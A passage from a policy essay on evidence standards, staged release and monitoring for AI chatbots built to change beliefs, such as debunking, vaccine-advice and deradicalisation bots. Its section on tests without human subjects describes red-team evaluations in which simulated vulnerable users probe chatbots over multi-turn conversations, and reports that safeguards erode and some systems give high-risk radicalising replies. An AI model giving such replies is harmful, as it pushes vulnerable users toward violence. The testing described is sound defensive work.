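The Act does not cover systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so it may not apply to a trial even though it would apply to the public version. The disclosure duty also exempts systems that the law authorises for preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A police chatbot for suspected extremists might qualify, although the people it talked to would have more to lose than most from not knowing it was an AI.

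## How much evidence should be required before release, and who should require it?

No regulator, funder or AI laboratory appears to have published a standard for how much evidence a belief-change system needs before release. The EU's disclosure rule doesn't require a provider to show that its chatbot works. Funders may set conditions in grant agreements, and laboratories may have internal launch rules that outsiders can't see. But in July 2026 Wardle and colleagues called for standards on transparency and frameworks for assessing harm, which suggests that researchers have no agreed standard. Anyone who wants to apply a standard now has to adapt one from another field.

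### Standards from other fields

The most demanding model comes from the Society for Prevention Research, whose members study programmes to prevent problems such as drug use and crime. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) sets out the society's requirements for efficacy, effectiveness and scale-up, and each stage adds to the requirements of the one before.

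To claim efficacy, researchers need a control group, a later follow-up and no sign of serious harm. If participants might try to please the researchers, someone who did not deliver the programme must collect at least one measure. The claim must name the programme, outcome, population, time and setting. For DebunkBot, the claim might be that the GPT-4 Turbo version lowered belief in a self-chosen conspiracy theory among American adults on a paid survey panel, for two months after one conversation.

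Gottfredson and colleagues consider six months a reasonable minimum for follow-up, but nobody seems to have followed users of DebunkBot, the best-studied belief-change system, for longer than two months.

To claim effectiveness, researchers must test the programme under ordinary conditions and show that loyalty to their own invention has not biased the result. Ideally, someone who has never been on the developer's team collects and analyses the data. Only programmes that pass should expand, and researchers should then evaluate the expansion. The society's earlier standards did not require this evaluation, but the committee added it because a programme's advantage can shrink or grow as the alternatives change. This applies to debunking chatbots because the general assistants people might use instead keep improving.

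The standards forbid an efficacy claim if a programme does serious harm, but surprisingly they list measuring side effects as merely desirable. Researchers can't rule out harm they haven't looked for, so trials of belief-change systems should have to measure side effects.

The UK Medical Research Council's framework is more flexible. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) divides research into development, feasibility, evaluation and implementation, but a team can begin at any phase, even if the programme is already in public use. Before a feasibility study, the team sets progression criteria, which are the results it needs to go further. If the results fall short, the team can repeat the phase, go back or stop. The developers of a public debunking site might require half of visitors to finish a conversation. Most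 visitors to DebunkBot left early, so under that rule its makers would have had to improve the site before paying for a large field trial.

Skivington and colleagues also want researchers to answer the questions that matter most to decision-makers, even if the answers are less certain. That is good advice for a health service that needs to know whether a chatbot works better than its leaflet. But a developer could use it to excuse a weak trial, so the framework works best alongside firm rules about control groups.

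CONSORT-AI is a guideline on what reports of AI trials should contain, not on how good the results must be. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm, how people used its output, and an analysis of its errors. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 later trials. The typical report covered 90% of the items, but the algorithm version was often missing, and without it a buyer can't tell whether the product on sale is the one researchers tested. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required the guideline.

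In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside advisers about a closer case, a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe for depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. The advisers wanted a stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and a count of how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision. They thought selling the chatbot without a prescription would be much riskier, and letting it diagnose people by itself riskier still. For these uses, they also wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

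This advice is not binding, and it covers only products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Believing that NASA faked the moon landings is not a psychiatric condition, so the advice would not cover DebunkBot.

In August 2026, the FDA published a wider discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments on it (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 arrived, with widely differing advice. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's risk factors include how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Both factors are useful for grading belief-change systems, but a standard should also consider how many people a system reaches and how easily they can avoid it.

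### What tests without human subjects can add

Developers can find some dangerous faults before anyone uses the system. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising users. In Jankowicz's interview, the foundation's Mackenzie Rice says earlier safety work focused on whether chatbots would help someone plan an attack. Her team wanted to know how chatbots respond while someone is still developing the motivation to cause harm.

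In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a method for testing chatbots' safeguards. The team wrote messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and asked experts, including some who work directly with people leaving violent extremism, to check that they were realistic. A simulated user then held a multi-turn conversation with each chatbot, because safeguards can fail in longer exchanges. Human and AI judges scored the conversations, with expert judgement as the final reference.

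In some scenarios the simulated user asks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or leave something out. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges decide it failed. Rice chose not to require a unanimous verdict because people disagree about what counts as harm at this early stage. That is a sensible rule for a benchmark, but an operator should also read the conversations that narrowly passed to find out why, for example, two out of five judges thought a reply was dangerous.

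The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) reports a similar test that included companion chatbots. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a summary of the findings, reports that one system, Arya, gave 162 higher-risk responses out of 180, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream systems. The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, an increase that a test with only one question per conversation would have missed.

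Developers of belief-change systems could also test a chatbot on simulated users to see whether it becomes hostile when a user is rude, invents evidence when pressed or gives dangerous medical advice. Failing these tests is a good reason to delay release, but passing them is only a reason to move on to a trial with people, because a simulated extremist has no beliefs to change and can't become more dangerous afterward.

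### Releasing a system in stages

An operator can move a system from the laboratory to general use in stages, with less supervision at each stage. Suppose a health service is launching a vaccine adviser. Nurses might monitor every conversation live for the first 100 parents, then review each one afterwards until the adviser has served 500 parents. After that, they might check only a weekly sample.

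The size of each stage determines which harms it can detect. The table uses the earlier 3 ÷ *n* rule to show how common a serious harm could still be when nobody in that stage has suffered one.

| People served without a serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Cases that rate would mean among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

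A system that will argue with millions of people needs further stages of testing after the first 500 conversations, because even if all 500 are safe, it could still cause thousands of serious harms at that scale.

Operators should also base each step on results, not just on the number of people served. The Medical Research Council's progression criteria are useful here. For example, the health service might decide in advance that its adviser can move to lighter supervision only if reviewers find no dangerous advice and parents can reach a nurse whenever they ask for one.

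Staff can follow a conversation as it happens and interrupt if needed, without stalling it by approving every reply before the user sees it. In a trial of the AI therapist Therabot, staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, according to the FDA's summary. Operators of belief-change systems could do the same for their first few hundred users, as long as they tell them that staff are reading.

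### A graded scheme for four uses

The scheme below combines these standards with the evidence from belief-change trials. No authority has adopted it. For every use, the developer would preregister the main trial, fix and publish the model version, check the accuracy of the system's claims, and report how many people in each group became more convinced. The other requirements depend on the use.

| Use | Minimum trial | Main outcomes | Follow-up | Consent |
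|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public site that people seek out | Randomised trial against an unrelated chat and a written rebuttal | Focal belief; accuracy on true and false claims | Two months before release; six months before claiming a lasting effect | A clear statement, before the conversation, that the AI will argue against the belief |
| Health service's vaccine adviser | Randomised trial in clinics against the best leaflet | Vaccinations; dangerous medical errors | Until the dose is due, plus time for late appointments | The same, plus separate permission to check vaccination records |
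| Platform default | The public site's trial, then a field trial that randomises who receives the offer | The public site's outcomes, plus sharing, trust and serious harms | Six months, with another check after a year | An offer that people can refuse permanently |
| System for people referred as extremists | Supervised pilot, then a randomised trial of the usual programme with and without the chatbot | Independent risk assessments; contact with extremist groups; serious incidents | Two years before wider use; arrest records for at least five | Refusal without penalty, and no effect on release |

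A public site gets the lightest requirements because visitors choose to use it and can close the page. The scheme allows release after a two-month follow-up, though Gottfredson and colleagues recommend six months for an efficacy claim. Waiting the extra four months would show more about how long the benefit lasts, but would do little to protect visitors from a bad conversation.

DebunkBot would nearly meet these requirements. Its makers have compared debunking dialogues with unrelated chats and, after the Kirk shooting, with a list of facts. They would still need to show that the public version, which had moved to Gemini, works about as well as the GPT versions they tested.

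The vaccine adviser has to meet a higher standard because parents may trust it as they would a nurse, and a single wrong answer about an allergy could injure a child. Suppose 75% of parents who receive the leaflet vaccinate their child, and the service hopes the chatbot will raise this to 78%. The trial would then need about 3,100 parents in each group, by the formula used earlier for reoffending. A regional health service may see enough parents in a few months, and the trial can also serve as the first stage of the launch.

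The chatbot doesn't always need to beat the leaflet. A service might want it for parents who can't read the leaflet easily or who have questions at night. The service could then accept a chatbot that does slightly worse than the leaflet, provided it decides beforehand how much worse is acceptable. If the chatbot costs more and is meant to replace a leaflet that already works, it should have to do better.

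A platform could, by default, have a bot offer to discuss a conspiracy theory whenever a user mentions one. The bot should start arguing only if the user accepts. Because the platform can choose the target belief for an enormous number of people at once, an independent panel should approve the targets, and outside researchers should analyse the trial. They should examine the results separately for users with different politics and languages, because a good average could hide a bad reaction in one group.

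Large platforms can also meet a strict standard more easily than anyone else. A trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in serious harms from one in 1,000 users to two in 1,000. A trial that size would be very expensive for a university, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could recruit the participants quickly.

Systems for people referred for extremism need the most caution, but no trial of a realistic size can show that these systems prevent attacks. A trial can instead measure the share of people still in contact with an extremist group after two years. If the chatbot reduced that share from 40% to 24%, about 130 people in each arm of the trial would be enough to detect the difference, as in the earlier table on reoffending. For people in custody, the two years should begin on release, because contact is much harder in custody.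 A good result would allow the operator to claim only that the chatbot reduces contact.

Under this scheme, Aldous could run as a supervised pilot, but the three-month figures from 52 users would not be enough to justify offering it more widely. An operator that can't let people refuse freely or arrange independent assessments could still use a chatbot to connect people with a human mentor, which takes much less evidence to justify.

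### Monitoring and retesting

Even a good trial becomes less informative as the system and its users change. After release, operators should keep reading a random sample of conversations, in addition to any that users or automatic filters flag. If 1% of conversations contain a serious fault, a weekly sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Reviewers also need a way to hear from people who have stopped using the system, such as a complaints form that a parent or doctor can use.

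Checking a sample of replies can catch bad ones, but not a gradual loss of benefit. To detect that loss, the operator needs to keep measuring the trial's main outcome and keep giving the existing alternative to a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users. A health service could compare vaccination rates between that group and the AI system's users every few months.

The system may also change even if the operator doesn't change it. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. An operator should therefore pay for access to a fixed, dated version where possible, and run the same set of test conversations every week to catch unannounced changes.

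How much retesting a change needs depends on what it could affect.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Layout or a broken link | Check that the system still works |
| Rewritten prompt or new model | Repeat the simulated conversations and accuracy checks, then randomly assign some users to the old and new versions |
| New target belief, new audience or new use of personal data | Run a new trial that meets the standard for that use |

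Operators should publish these rules before release. The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out its planned updates. Urgent fixes are an exception. If a chatbot is telling parents that a dangerous allergy doesn't matter, the operator should switch it off or correct it immediately, and test the correction afterwards.

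Speakers at the FDA's meeting disagreed about who could do this checking. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, thought developers should test their own systems continually while the agency audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that regulators often approve products first and evaluate the problems later. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to give independent researchers an interface for testing models and simulating crises.

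Jacobson's division of work is realistic, because no agency could run a new trial for every update. But an audit based only on the developer's test results could miss whatever the developer failed to test. Giving independent researchers access to the system would fix much of this, particularly if they can run their tests without warning.

### The case against a high bar

Strict standards also do harm when they delay useful systems. Suppose an AI vaccine adviser would persuade one more parent in every hundred to vaccinate their child than the current leaflet does, and a health service could offer it to 100,000 parents a year. A six-month delay would mean 500 fewer vaccinated children. Nobody could identify those children, so officials may worry less about them than about a single child harmed by a chatbot they approved.

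Before the trial, however, nobody knows whether the chatbot is better. If it deters one more parent in a hundred, releasing it immediately would mean the same 500 fewer vaccinations. The HPV trial, in which chatbots did no better than the government's own text, is a reason not to assume a benefit. In a staged launch, the service would offer the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of parents for those six months. It would learn whether the chatbot helps, and if it does, the delay would lose at most 250 vaccinations rather than 500.

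Waiting for evidence does the most harm after a sudden event. After an assassination, for example, conspiracy theories appear before a developer could finish a six-month trial. The solution is to approve the system beforehand, using trials on earlier events, and to check only its facts about the new event.

A harder objection to a strict standard is that general chatbots already argue with huge numbers of people. Several speakers at the FDA meeting said that many people use them for emotional support, though some of those speakers represented companies that wanted lighter rules. Thomas Hull, who spoke about Slingshot AI's wellness app, argued that well-designed products could help these people at low risk and didn't need overly prescriptive new regulations. A strict standard for belief-change systems could leave the public with general assistants that nobody has tested for changing beliefs.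 It could also give developers a reason to relabel a debunking chatbot as an information service, especially since chatbots told to inform people lowered belief about as much as those told to persuade them.

This is a good reason to use a general assistant as a control arm. If a specialised vaccine chatbot does no better than the assistant parents already have on their phones, they lose little by waiting for it. If it does much better, the health service has a strong case for launching it quickly.

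Relabelling is harder to prevent, but a regulator can look at what an operator does as well as what it calls the product. An operator that chooses a target belief, writes instructions to weaken it and reports a drop in that belief as a success is running a belief-change system. General assistants should still have to pass tests like the Christchurch Call Foundation's. They would face a lighter standard than specialised systems even where the effects on users are similar, which is a weakness of any scheme based on purpose.

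Politicians, advertisers and people who spread rumours about vaccines don't have to run a trial before they try to persuade people. A government that licensed persuasive chatbots could refuse one that criticised its policies. People who set out to deceive would be unlikely to apply for a licence, so the rules would hold back honest debunkers more than the people they are trying to answer.

For a public site, this objection is strong enough to rule out requiring a legal licence. A developer should be free to publish a chatbot that openly argues its case, just as anyone can publish a book. But a health service lends its authority to what it hands out, a platform can show one argument to millions of people, and a prison has power over the people it refers, so it is fair to ask more of them than of an ordinary speaker.

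The cost of trials could also keep small developers out of the market. At the FDA meeting, the head of one small company described heavy regulatory and financial hurdles, and another said that long regulatory cycles were a problem for start-ups. Public funders could help by paying for shared trials that compare several chatbots with the same leaflet. Even Gottfredson and colleagues thought it "premature and inappropriate" to turn many of their standards into requirements for prevention programmes at the time. They wanted researchers to aim higher, but did not want officials to reject every programme that fell short. The graded scheme follows that advice for public sites, but the same leniency would be hard to justify for people in custody.

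### Who should require the evidence

For a public site, funders and journals can impose most of the requirements. A funder can make payment depend on preregistration and follow-up, and a journal can refuse a trial report that leaves out the model version. The record of CONSORT-AI suggests that recommending these things is not enough.

Buyers have more power to require evidence. Bradley Karlin, of the US health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA meeting that organisations paying for digital mental health tools now expect evidence from real-world use as well as randomised trials. A health service can require the same evidence in its contract for an AI vaccine adviser without waiting for a new law, and can include the right to end the contract if a new model fails its retest.

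Platforms have no outside buyer to demand evidence for their defaults, so a regulator should require it and ensure that independent researchers can inspect it. The regulator should judge how good the trial is and whether the disclosure is honest, and let the independent panel decide which beliefs are false.

For people referred as extremists, the government often buys the system, regulates it and has power over its users. An independent ethics and research body should therefore approve each stage and have the authority to stop the programme. The operator should remain responsible for what happens after approval. Abrams warned that companies could use an official authorisation as a defence when harmed users seek redress, and people in custody already have fewer ways to complain than most.
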